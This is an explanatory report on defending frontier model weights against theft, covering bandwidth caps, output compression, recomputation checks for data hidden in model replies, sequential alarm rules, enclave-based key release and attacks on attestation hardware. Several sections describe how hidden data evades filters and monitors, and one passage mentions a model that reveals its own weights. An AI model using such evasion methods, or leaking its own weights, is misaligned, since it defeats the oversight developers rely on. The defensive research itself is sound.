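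The terabyte of text is a rough guess and seems to contain a mistake. Rinberg starts from the trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models. At his two bytes per token, that is 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes he gives. He then counts half the tokens as output and assumes OpenAI produces four times as much, which would give 4 terabytes a day, and the thief would need only six hours. But a reader estimated that only a tenth of tokens are output, which would lower the total to about 0.8 terabytes a day.

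That reader estimated that, in 2026, each data centre would send out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day and the weights would take up 1 to 10 terabytes. Rinberg largely agreed. Both numbers have grown, so a day is still a reasonable central guess for the delay, although the ranges allow anything from a few hours to ten days.

In Brown and colleagues' example, too, most of the delay depends on the thief's fear of getting caught. Their 100 million users would receive a total of 3 terabytes of text a day, so a thief who used the whole connection could take the 3.6-terabyte model in 1.2 days. The bandwidth limit alone guarantees only that delay. Brown and colleagues calculate 6,000 days because they assume the thief uses only 1/5,000 of the traffic to stay hidden.

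A limit gives even less protection to a small secret. Rinberg describes an organisation that runs a public model with a private 100-megabyte add-on. If the organisation's normal traffic is a gigabyte a day, a thief could extract the add-on at that rate in 2.4 hours.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how far several methods could shrink the legitimate traffic. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic. In the simplest method, a second language model predicts a reply word by word, and the server sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. A copy of that model outside the restricted network restores the exact text. This reduced real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their original size, or 9 percent with add-ons trained on particular topics. At 9 percent, the bandwidth limit could be about eleven times tighter, and the one-day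 theft would take about eleven days.

The strong model can also rewrite its reply as briefly as possible before the server compresses it. On competition mathematics, rewriting and compression together reduced replies to between 3 and 4 percent of their original size. That would lengthen a one-day theft to nearly a month, although Rinberg's post claims only 20 days. The customer receives the shorter reply instead of the original, and the researchers did not check whether it was as clear or as useful for learning.

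Their most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the restricted network drafts an answer, then generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model can run its own copy of the small one to reproduce the questions, so it has to send out only ten bits of answers, between 0.06 and 0.4 percent of a normal reply. If the method always worked, the theft would take at least 250 days.

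The method often fails. On problems that the small model had got wrong and the strong one could solve, the strong model's ten answers to the small model's questions enabled it to solve 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the benefit came from checking its work. The strong model also had the correct solution in front of it while answering, which would not be the case with a real customer. Rinberg and colleagues do not present the method as ready for use. Even the simpler methods require both copies of a model to produce identical predictions, and small numerical differences between machines can prevent that.

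The thief's and the developer's compression largely cancel out. If the thief compresses a terabyte of weights to 100 gigabytes, and the developer compresses a terabyte of daily text to 90 gigabytes and limits the connection to that amount per day, stealing the model would still use the whole connection for about a day.

Compressing the text also does less against a thief who hides data in ordinary replies. The hidden bits have to survive compression, or the thief could not read them at the other end, so they do not shrink with the text around them. A thief who was hiding 0.6 gigabytes a day could continue at that rate, and the theft would still take 188 days.

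### Spare capacity

A reader of Rinberg's post objected that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours while a thief used the whole connection. The reader argued that the important factors are how much spare capacity the limit allows for busy periods and how long a thief could continue an obvious attack before being stopped.

Rinberg agreed with both points. He expected the spare capacity to be of the same order of magnitude as the normal traffic, and thought a thief was unlikely to take over all of it. A thief who controlled a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long. He valued the limit because it holds even if every other assumption about the thief is wrong. It is also simple enough to check, since it could be fewer than 200 lines of code, or just the capacity of a wire.

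But spare capacity can remove much of the delay. Suppose customers use a terabyte a day and the developer sets the limit at 1.5 terabytes. The thief can then send half a terabyte a day without delaying any customer's replies. If a tenth-size copy of a one-terabyte model is good enough, sending it would take about five hours. Developers can reduce this problem by allowing short bursts of traffic while capping the daily total. They would still have to leave room for unusually busy days, and the thief could use that room on a quiet day.

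### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

The purpose of the delay depends on how long the theft would otherwise take. A fast theft is over before anyone can react. For example, a thief who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the file from each. For a one-terabyte model, that is only 100 megabytes per server, so a limit on each server would achieve little without a limit on the data centre's total.

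An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, which gives people time to investigate and cut the connection. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have overtaken the stolen one by the time it finishes.

In this scheme, the bandwidth limit turns a fast theft into an intermediate one. Monitoring and response must then stop the theft or force the thief to send so little data that it becomes a slow one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes one technique for this, which limits how fast hidden data can leave undetected.

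By this measure, the limit fails for Brown and colleagues' video service, where a thief could copy out the compressed weights in seven minutes. It succeeds for the service with images, but leaves the security team less than four days. Theft from the text-only service would take 188 days, which gives the team far longer, though the model might well still be in use when the thief finished.

RAND's suggested cap of 5 percent of the weights per year would make a theft slow, but for a one-terabyte model it allows only about 140 megabytes of outbound data a day. A service that sends its customers a terabyte of text a day sends more than 7,000 times that much. Even if it could replace every reply with ten yes-or-no answers, it would need to send at least 600 megabytes a day. Such a cap could therefore protect weights in storage or on an isolated research network, but not on servers that answer questions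 from a large number of users.

Delaying a theft also does more to protect a company's commercial lead than to prevent dangerous misuse. A company loses little if a rival obtains a model that is two years out of date. But Anthropic adopted its limit because of models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, and a model that can help with that will still be able to two years later.

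## Checking model outputs for hidden data

A bandwidth limit has to leave room for replies to customers, so traffic classification has to find any pieces of the weights that a thief hides in those replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Roy Rinberg and four colleagues, one of them at Anthropic, proposes recomputing a random sample of replies to check whether the server sent what the model would have produced.

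### Why simpler filters leave a gap

The simplest classifier is pattern matching, which searches outgoing text for suspicious content such as long runs of digits or blocks of encoded data. This catches a thief who sends raw weights, but it can also flag tables of numbers or computer code that customers legitimately asked for, and a thief can avoid any pattern they know about.

A better filter measures how predictable the text is. It uses a language model to calculate the probability of each token in a reply, given the tokens before it, and flags the reply if its tokens are too improbable on average. With a vocabulary of around 65,000 tokens, a thief who picked each token freely could send about 16 bits of the weights per token, but the reply would be gibberish and the filter would flag it.

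A more careful thief chooses only among tokens that make sense. If "big" and "large" are about equally likely, one can stand for a 0 and the other for a 1. The reply reads normally and is as predictable as an ordinary one. An accomplice could also ask the model for a list of random numbers, where almost any digits look right.

Improving the filter does not solve the problem. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn. It shows that if basic cryptography works, then for any filter that runs in a reasonable time, there is a way to hide data in text so that the filter flags it hardly more often than text with no hidden data. The theorem's method may be too slow to use, but practical methods for language models can hide almost as much data as the theory allows.

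The entropy of honest replies limits how much data a thief can hide in the model's output. This entropy is roughly the number of bits needed to record which of the plausible replies the model gave, so the defender needs to reduce the number of replies that could be honest.

### Recomputing a reply

A model's replies vary because the server picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. But the server generates its random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same random numbers. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the server should have picked.

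The check has five steps:

1. The API server, which passes messages between customers and the inference server, records every prompt, reply and seed, along with the versions of the model and code in use.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the prompt and the complete reply through its own trusted copy of the model, which gives the probabilities of the next token at every position.
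4. It uses the seed to find the token that honest sampling would have picked at each position. It then scores the token the customer received by how likely honest sampling was to produce it.
5. The security team investigates if too many tokens have low scores.

The verification server uses the customer's text as the context at every position instead of writing its own reply. If it wrote its own, one harmless difference would change everything that followed, since "the cat sat on" and "the cat sat beside" have different continuations. Using the customer's text also lets the model process all the positions at once, which typically gives three to ten times the throughput of writing a reply.

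Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 50 percent, "blue" 30 percent and "green" 20 percent. In one common sampling method, "red" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.5, "blue" those from 0.5 to 0.8, and "green" the rest. If the seed produces 0.6, the server should pick "blue". A reply with "green" is then suspicious, although a predictability filter would not flag a word with a 20 percent chance.

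This check also works for the list of random numbers, because the seed determines which digits the model should have given, even though any digits might look right to a reader.

### Why honest servers still disagree

Two honest runs with the same seed do not always match, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

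AI chips make much smaller errors of this kind. The errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers, which varies with, among other things, how many requests they are handling at once. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, a tiny error can also send a token through different parts.

Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times to measure how much its output varied. At about 95 percent of the points in the resulting texts, the next token was always the same. About 5 percent of points had two different next tokens, and 0.2 percent had more. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, 99.8 percent of points had only one. They conclude that much of the variation comes from conditions at a busy service, though the two tests also used different models.

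The score therefore has to allow for small errors. In the colour example, where the boundary is at 0.8, rounding could turn "blue" into "green" if the random number were 0.795, but not plausibly if it were 0.6. The method centres a bell curve on the random number and measures how much of the curve falls within each token's range. For 0.795 and a standard deviation of 0.01, "blue" scores 69 percent and "green" 31 percent, and the check would accept either.

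The experiments used a different sampling method, which adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Under this method, a token is acceptable if small errors could plausibly have given it the highest total.

*DiFR* (2025), a companion paper led by Adam Karvonen, uses the same scoring to test whether a company that runs an open model for customers has quietly altered it. The test detected one such alteration, storing the weights at 4 bits each, almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. Because the check also finds bugs, developers have a reason to run it even if they never face a thief, but many alerts will come from bugs.

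### How much a thief can still send

If the check accepts any of k tokens at a given position, the thief can hide log2(k) bits there by choosing among them. That is 0 bits with one acceptable token, 1 bit with two, 2 bits with four and 3 bits with eight.

In a five-token reply, the check might accept one token at the first position, two at the second, one at the third, four at the fourth and one at the last. The reply then has 2 × 4 = 8 acceptable versions, so it can carry 3 bits of hidden data. Without the check, it could carry 16 bits per token, or 5 × 16 = 80 bits.

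Suppose the check accepts two tokens at 2 percent of the positions in a 1,000-token reply and only one everywhere else. The thief can then send 20 bits, about 0.1 percent of the 16,000 possible without the check. A stricter threshold would leave less room for hidden data but would also reject more legitimate tokens.

This is an upper limit on what the thief can send by any method that uses only acceptable tokens. To reach it, the accomplice who receives the replies would need to know which tokens were acceptable at each position, which requires the seed and a very accurate copy of the model's probabilities. Assuming the accomplice has both is generous to the thief, but not absurd. The thief may already have stolen a smaller model that the company also serves, and could hide the large model's weights in the smaller model's replies. Or the accomplice could train an imitation that is accurate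 for a narrow set of prompts.

A thief might also search for replies with unusually many acceptable alternatives. To hinder this, a trusted system can generate each random number from a secret key and the tokens already chosen. Rinberg and colleagues prove that, with this defence, a thief who can try only a limited number of continuations gets little more than the average amount of room to hide data.

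### The experiment

The researchers tested four open models with between 3 billion and about 30 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. To learn how honest tokens score, they generated replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts, about 250,000 tokens in all. For each threshold, they calculated how many honest tokens the check would reject and how much data an undetected thief could send. They did not test a particular attack.

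The score did not work well enough alone, because about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 got the worst possible score. The researchers added a second test, which ranks each token by the probability the model gave it before the random numbers are applied. A token with a good score is "safe". A token with a poor score is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it does not. They tried several rank cutoffs, including the top 4 and top 8. With a cutoff of 8, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

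For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the extractable information to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. The check was slightly less effective with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10^-2 (1 percent) in the abstract but as 10^-2 percent (0.01 percent) in the list of contributions. The second is almost certainly right, because the graphs of the results show the rate in percent.

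The difference matters because this is the share of honest tokens, not whole replies, that the check wrongly flags as dangerous. At 0.01 percent, a 500-token reply has about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one false alarm. At 1 percent, the chance is more than 99 percent. Even at the lower rate, a service that produces a terabyte of text a day, or about 500 billion tokens at two bytes each, would have about 50 million false alarms daily.

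The 200-fold slowdown is relative to having no filter at all, when a thief could fill the replies with gibberish. In the previous section's 188-day theft, the thief was already hiding data in normal prose, at about 4 bits per word. The check would cut that to roughly 0.1 bits per word, or half a percent of the maximum, so the theft would take about 40 times as long, around twenty years. But if the thief controls all of the traffic and needs only a tenth-size copy, the 200 days shrink to 20.

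The experiments used plain sampling, but many commercial services generate text in more complicated ways. For example, in speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one approves or replaces them, which saves time. Some versions approve any draft token that is likely enough, even if the large model would have picked another. The check then has to accept more tokens, which lets a thief hide more data in the output.

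### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues leave each developer to decide how to combine the scores of many tokens into an alert. No single rule suits every theft, because a thief could concentrate the data in one account's replies, put a little into the first token of replies to thousands of accounts, or spread it across all the output from one chip.

A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), shows how much the choice of alarm rule matters. It first tested raising the alarm at the first dangerous token, a rule that Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed. This rule gave a false alarm in 98 to 100 percent of sequences of 250 honest replies. Each sequence contained about 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, so even an error rate of 0.01 percent per token would produce about 5 to 11 false alarms.

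The rule also missed a thief who did not know the seed. That thief used only tokens the model ranked highly, so the check marked many of them as suspicious but none as dangerous. The thief could leak an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, which is more than the 0.08 bits allowed by the 0.5 percent limit (0.5 percent of 16 bits). A developer that ignores suspicious tokens therefore can't rely on that limit.

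Their alternative accumulates evidence over many replies. The verification server checks each reply for a mismatch that rounding errors cannot easily explain. The developer has already measured how often honest replies contain one. The server keeps a running total that starts at 1, multiplying it by a larger number if the reply has such a mismatch and by a smaller number if it doesn't. It raises the alarm when the total reaches 200.

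Suppose 10 percent of honest replies contain such a mismatch. The server could multiply the total by 5.5 after each reply with a mismatch and by 0.5 after each reply without one. The average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest replies don't raise the total on average. If a thief's changes raise the share of mismatched replies to half, the total typically passes 200 after about eleven replies.

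Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, guarantees that an honest server's total has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 percent) chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for errors in measuring the honest rate, which brings the overall risk of a false alarm to 1 percent. They average seven of these totals, each counting mismatches of a different size.

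This method caught a thief who didn't know the seed every time, usually within 6 to 14 replies, and gave no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to tokens where two candidates were nearly tied and an honest server might have made the same change. The table shows the fastest leak of this kind tested on each model.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest replies with a mismatch | Leak rate (bits per token) | Detected within 250 replies |
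|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

Slower leaks were harder to detect. On Llama-3.2-3B, halving the rate to 0.018 bits per token reduced detection to 46 percent, and at 0.007 bits the method detected nothing.

The two models that let the thief hide the most data are both mixture-of-experts models, and both produce more mismatches even when no data is hidden. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause, since the models also differ in other ways.

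If a service produced 500 billion tokens a day and each leaked 0.03 bits, leaking a terabyte would take about 530 days, and leaking a copy one-tenth that size would take 53 days. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 17 replies of 500 tokens, so the check, like a bandwidth limit, does almost nothing to protect a secret that small.

A real developer could probably detect more than these results suggest. The researchers measured the honest rate on only 125 replies per model. A type of mismatch could be missing from such a small sample by luck, so they set an allowance of 5.6 percent even for types that never occurred in it. A developer with millions of honest replies could set a far smaller allowance. It could also monitor more than 250 replies, a tiny fraction of the number needed to steal the weights.

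The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the prompts, hardware and software stay similar to those in the honest sample. A new kind of customer or a software update could invalidate the guarantee. The developer also has to collect the honest sample when it knows that nobody has compromised the server.

### What the developer has to trust

The verification server checks the log, so the log must contain the replies that were actually sent. If a compromised inference server could write the log, it could record a genuine reply and send a different one. The API server therefore has to keep the log, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry on several systems, so that a thief would have to change every copy.

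The server must also choose which replies to check in a way the thief cannot predict. If 1 percent of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one, however many replies the service sends. To have the same chance of including at least 100, the sample needs 12,460. Checking samples of this size takes little compute, but the server may not recognise a doctored reply when it checks one, because a careful thief's reply might differ from the honest one by only a single near-tie.

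The seeds must be trustworthy too. A thief who could choose the seed, or restart a reply until a useful one came up, could send a message through that choice while every token passed the check. The paper's threat model lets outside attackers choose seeds, but its detailed assumptions contradict this, and it advises developers not to let users set them. Developers should follow the stricter assumption, because the paper says the guarantees weaken sharply without it.

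The verification server needs a complete copy of the weights, so the check creates another place to steal them from. But this server has very little to send, so a bandwidth limit suits it much better than it suits the inference server. If it checked a million replies a day and sent out one bit for each to report a pass or a fail, an attacker would need more than 2,000 years to extract a one-terabyte model compressed to a tenth of its size.

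A flaw that lets a thief into the inference server might also let them into the verification server, which would be a common-cause failure. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running simpler code on the verification server, giving it to a separate team and keeping it almost entirely disconnected. Different hardware and software would reduce the risk further, but would probably also produce more rounding differences. The check would then have to tolerate more mismatches, which might give the thief slightly more room to hide data.

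Another option might be to verify the computation without rerunning the model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the inference server produce a short cryptographic tag that becomes invalid if anyone tampers with the computation. For LLaMA2, producing the tag added 0.97 percent to inference time, and checking it took 0.12 percent of inference time. The method is designed for customers who don't trust a cloud provider, not for stopping theft. To help prevent theft, it would have to prove both that the server ran the right model and that it picked tokens correctly.

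### What the check cannot see

The check covers only the text of replies. A compromised server could send unaltered text and hide data in the timing, for example by pausing slightly before some tokens. Developers can reduce this risk by sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths.

Checking outputs also covers only the route from the inference server to the customer. A developer with valid credentials could copy a checkpoint to outside storage, or a training job could leave one in a folder that anyone on the cluster can read. Someone could also steal an encrypted backup and later its much smaller key. None of these cases produces a model reply for the verification server to examine.

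Rinberg and colleagues mention that recomputation would miss a model whose intended behaviour includes revealing its own weights. Recomputation only checks whether a reply matches what the model would have produced. If the model itself would write out part of its weights, the trusted copy produces the same text and every token passes. Recomputation also misses distillation, which uses only genuine replies.

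### Matching replies to requests

The check can't recompute a reply without its prompt, so every reply must have one. Rinberg and colleagues turn this requirement into a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which a message may leave the inference server only if it answers an incoming request.

The rule stops a compromised server from initiating contact with the thief. Someone outside has to keep sending requests, and the thief has to collect the replies through customer accounts. This is why the researchers combine the rule with identity checks on customers. A thief who needs thousands of accounts has to pass a check for each one, and each account leaves a record that investigators can follow.

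By itself, a one-in-one-out rule does not limit the amount of data sent, since a short question can have a very long answer. It also does not restrict content, so an accomplice with a valid account can ask an ordinary question and receive a doctored reply without breaking the rule. Only recomputation might reveal that the reply was doctored.

### Responding to an alert

Replies that contain no hidden data regularly trigger the token-level check, so a developer that shut down a server at every dangerous token would soon have no servers running. Rinberg and colleagues therefore recommend a graded response.

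The mildest step is to slow down the accounts or chips that produce the most suspicious tokens, which reduces a possible leak without cutting anyone off. If the alerts continue, staff isolate the machine and check for unusual logins and changes to its code. They can also contact the customer, who may simply be using the model in a new way. When alerts appear on several separate systems, the incident team looks for what the systems have in common, such as a customer or software version.

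A developer could instead hold back each reply until it passes, and generate it again if it fails. This would prevent some leaks rather than report them afterwards, but the verification server would have to check every reply instead of a sample. At three to ten times the throughput of generation, checking would add very roughly a tenth to a third to the computing power used to generate the replies. Customers would wait longer, and the verification server would need a permanent connection to the service, which would make the server harder to isolate.

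Investigating alerts can also mean reading customers' conversations. To reduce this, the researchers suggest replacing each account's name with a code that changes regularly and counting suspicious tokens per code. Staff would then look more closely only at accounts whose count passes a threshold. But if the codes change too often, a patient thief's count resets to zero before it reaches the threshold.

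## Encrypted weights and the revocation of keys

A developer who encrypts a terabyte of weights can tolerate a thief getting the file, as long as the thief does not also get the key. But the key is typically only 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and bandwidth limits and output checks do little to protect a secret that small.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a design that releases the key only to servers that can prove what software they are running. When the companies published the design, Anthropic said it was "researching and building" the technology, so it is unclear how much of it protects Claude today.

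### From storage to use

The design uses a data key to encrypt the weights and a wrapping key to encrypt the data key. The wrapping key never leaves a key service, a separate system that uses it on request. The key service therefore processes only the 32-byte data key, not the terabyte of weights.

Computing on encrypted data is possible but not yet practical for models of this size. The design therefore uses confidential computing, as RAND recommends, and decrypts the weights inside an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read.

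A model gets from storage to use in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights with a data key and has the key service encrypt, or "wrap", that key. It puts the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key in cloud storage.
2. A program on the inference server starts an enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
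4. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the temporary public key and a fingerprint of the enclave's software. The enclave sends this document and the wrapped data key to the key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If everything matches, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
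6. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the thief controls everything outside the enclave, including the rest of the server, the network and the storage. This thief can copy the encrypted weights and intercept every message in these steps, but the data key remains secret because the key service sends it in a form that only this enclave can read.

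Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Approved software with a bug that leaked the weights would still pass. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend keeping the enclave program small and letting outsiders audit its source code. They also suggest a build process that always produces an identical file from the same source code, so that others can rebuild the program and check that nobody has added anything. The same program can load many models, so the developer should rarely need to change it.

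The AI chips are separate from the main processor, so they need enclave protection too. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, support their own enclaves. With these chips, the key service can release the data key directly to the chip, or the main processor can decrypt the weights in its own enclave and re-encrypt them for the chip. If a chip lacks this feature, the weights travel to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this setup is "not airtight".

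None of this helps if the unencrypted originals are still on a training server. For models that need SL4 or SL5, the paper suggests destroying the originals after encryption or training the model inside an enclave from the start.

### Who controls the key service

A thief who gets permission to use the wrapping key doesn't need to learn the key itself, so the people who grant that permission are an attractive target.

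The most convenient option is the cloud provider's key service, which may already support attestation checks. But a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the policy to allow their own account to decrypt, and use the key service to unwrap the data key. The thief then gets the weights even though the encryption and the enclave both work as designed. The provider could do the same, because it runs the key service.

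The developer could instead run a key service on its own machine, so that a thief would need more than the cloud account to edit the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this eliminates the risk of a thief editing the policy, which seems too strong, since a thief could take over the account of whoever administers the new machine. But the developer would have to secure the connection and write software that checks attestation documents correctly. A mistake in that software could let a malicious enclave pass.

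In the strictest version, the key service runs inside the enclave and the wrapping key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND as effectively requiring this for SL4 and SL5. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, however, so the key may exist only in the memory of an enclave that must never shut down. A power failure could then make every encrypted copy of the model permanently unreadable. The developer could keep a spare key elsewhere, but someone could steal it.

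The developer should log every request to the key service, wherever the service is. An enclave needs the service only while it loads the model, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline the rest of the time for particularly risky models. That would suit a research model that staff load once a week, but it would be much less useful for a commercial model, where new servers may start at any hour.

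### Revocation, rotation and re-encryption

Revocation means that the key service stops unwrapping the data key. The developer can revoke access for one account, for every enclave running a particular program, or for everyone.

One important use of key revocation is to retire old software. Suppose version 3 of the enclave program has a flaw that lets an intruder run their own code inside it, and the developer replaces it with version 4. If the key service still accepts version 3, a thief can start a copy of it. The copy passes attestation because it really is version 3, and the thief then exploits the flaw to take the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The developer prevents it by revoking version 3's access.

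But revocation affects only future requests for the data key. An enclave that already has the key can keep using it until someone shuts the enclave down, and a thief who has copied the key can use it without making another request.

Rotation replaces a key with a newer one. To rotate the wrapping key, the key service unwraps each data key and wraps it again with the new wrapping key, which is quick because each data key is only 32 bytes. Rotation limits how long a stolen wrapping key remains useful, but it leaves the data key and the encrypted weights unchanged. The developer has to find and rewrap every data key before deleting the old wrapping key, or some backups will become unreadable.

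Re-encryption means decrypting the weights and encrypting them again with a new data key. The developer has to rewrite a terabyte for every copy it keeps. The old data key cannot open the new files, but the old files stay readable until the developer destroys either all of them or every copy of the keys that open them.

The table shows how much each measure helps, depending on what the thief already has.

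| What the thief has | Revoke access | Rotate the wrapping key | Re-encrypt with a new data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login that can request the data key | Blocks future requests | No help while the login works | No help while the login works |
| An encrypted copy and its wrapped data key | Keeps the copy unreadable while the refusal holds | Little help, because the same data key still opens the copy | Makes the copy unreadable if the developer destroys all the old keys |
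| The data key alone | No help | No help | Makes the key useless if the developer destroys all the old files |
| The data key and an encrypted copy | No help | No help | No help |
| Decrypted weights | No help | No help | No help |

If a thief takes only an encrypted copy of the weights, the developer can still reduce the risk by re-encrypting its remaining copies and destroying the old keys. Otherwise, the thief can store the file and wait for a chance to break into the key service. Destroying the keys does not protect the stolen copy against a future advance that breaks the encryption.

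Rotating the wrapping key alone does not change the data key that encrypts the weights. A thief who broke into the key service a year later could still unwrap that data key and open the old encrypted file.

### The backup and the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design allows encrypted weights to be stored under weaker protection than the enclave has. This creates a problem for the bandwidth limit, even though encrypted weights look safe to store anywhere.

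Suppose a developer keeps a one-terabyte model on a network with RAND's suggested cap, so sending out the full file would take twenty years. The developer also keeps an encrypted backup with a storage company, outside the capped network, in case of a fire. The same data key decrypts both copies.

A thief who steals the storage account's password can download the encrypted backup, possibly within minutes. The bandwidth cap does not apply because the backup was already outside the capped network. To decrypt it, the thief only has to get the data key out of that network. The key is so small that a cap of about 140 megabytes a day would let more than four million keys of the same size leave daily.

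Stealing the key instead of the weights reduces M, the amount of data in the formula for how long a theft takes, from 8 trillion bits to 256, a factor of about 31 billion. Brown and colleagues assume a thief can hide 4 bits in each word of text, so the key would fit in a 64-word reply.

An attacker can steal the encrypted weights and the key in either order. A backup that leaked two years ago becomes readable once the attacker has its key, so the developer has to keep protecting the keys to copies that have already leaked.

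Either of two rules would close this gap. The first, for backups, is to treat encrypted weights like unencrypted ones and store every copy on a network with a bandwidth limit. A backup kept in case of fire can go to a second data centre with its own limit, after the kind of approval RAND wants for any full copy. Anthropic's ban on writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter would have the same effect if it covers encrypted weights too.

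This rule also makes the bandwidth limit more effective. Well-encrypted data looks random, so a thief cannot compress it. A thief who can reach only encrypted copies has to send the full terabyte, while a tenth of that might be enough with readable weights. Under RAND's cap, sending the full terabyte would take twenty years, and sending a tenth of it would take two. However, one forgotten backup breaks the rule.

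The second rule is that each backup should have its own data key, which the developer should never release to an inference server. A thief who takes over an inference enclave then gets a key that opens only the copy inside the capped network. The developer needs a backup's key only after a disaster, so it can keep the key service for backups offline and require two people to approve its use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give similar but looser advice. They say the same key should not protect too many copies, partly because ciphers become less safe when one key encrypts too much data, which is easy to do with files this large.

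Separate keys fail if one administrator can edit the policies for all of them, so the developer should use both rules. To support them, it should keep a list of every encrypted copy and the key that opens it. When it replaces a data key, it should destroy the old files promptly. It should also log large reads of encrypted weights, because a download from storage with no matching request for the key may be the first half of this theft.

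Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention backups only to say that insecure ones may expose the weights. Their paper covers the model only while it is answering questions, so a company could follow the whole design and still have insecure backups.

### Attacks on attestation hardware

Everything so far assumes that secrets stay inside the enclave and that only genuine hardware can sign an attestation document. Researchers have recently broken both assumptions on widely used processors.

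Two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, became public in 2025. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), an attacker using either one fits a device between a server's memory and its slot, and can then extract secrets from an enclave. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites another attack, WireTap, which also targets the connection to the memory and breaks the server version of SGX, an Intel enclave technology.

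TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the same weakness. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, but while the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn from repetitions. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Fixing the current designs requires changes to the processor hardware.

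*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can extract the key an Intel processor uses to certify its attestations. This is worse than the loss of one enclave's memory, because someone with that key could forge an attestation that approved software is running in a genuine enclave, and the key service would release the data key to them.

In the same paper, the researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which EPYC Milan, an AMD server processor, derives its attestation keys. Restricting physical access to the data centre would not have prevented this attack.

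According to the researchers, AMD chose to mitigate only some of the weaknesses that this family of attacks exploits, so a developer can't assume that an updated AMD server resists every attack in this family.

*TEE Anchor* points out that someone has to install the memory device by hand, so machines in a well-guarded data centre are harder to attack. This helps against outsiders but is less reassuring in the dispute about cloud providers' staff, who may be authorised to open a server.

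Guarding the building is also not enough if the key service accepts any genuine processor. A thief could buy a processor of the same type, extract its attestation key at home and forge an attestation from there. The developer can prevent this by accepting requests only from registered machines on its own network. The thief would then have to attack one of those machines.

RAND wants enclaves at SL4 and above to resist physical attacks. The Intel and AMD processors targeted in these attacks do not meet that standard. They still make theft harder for an intruder who has taken over the operating system remotely, as many real attackers do, but a defence against states cannot rely on them alone.

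### The stolen Microsoft signing key

There is no public case of a developer handling the theft of a key to a frontier model's weights. The best-documented theft of a comparably important key happened at Microsoft and led to the theft of email. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

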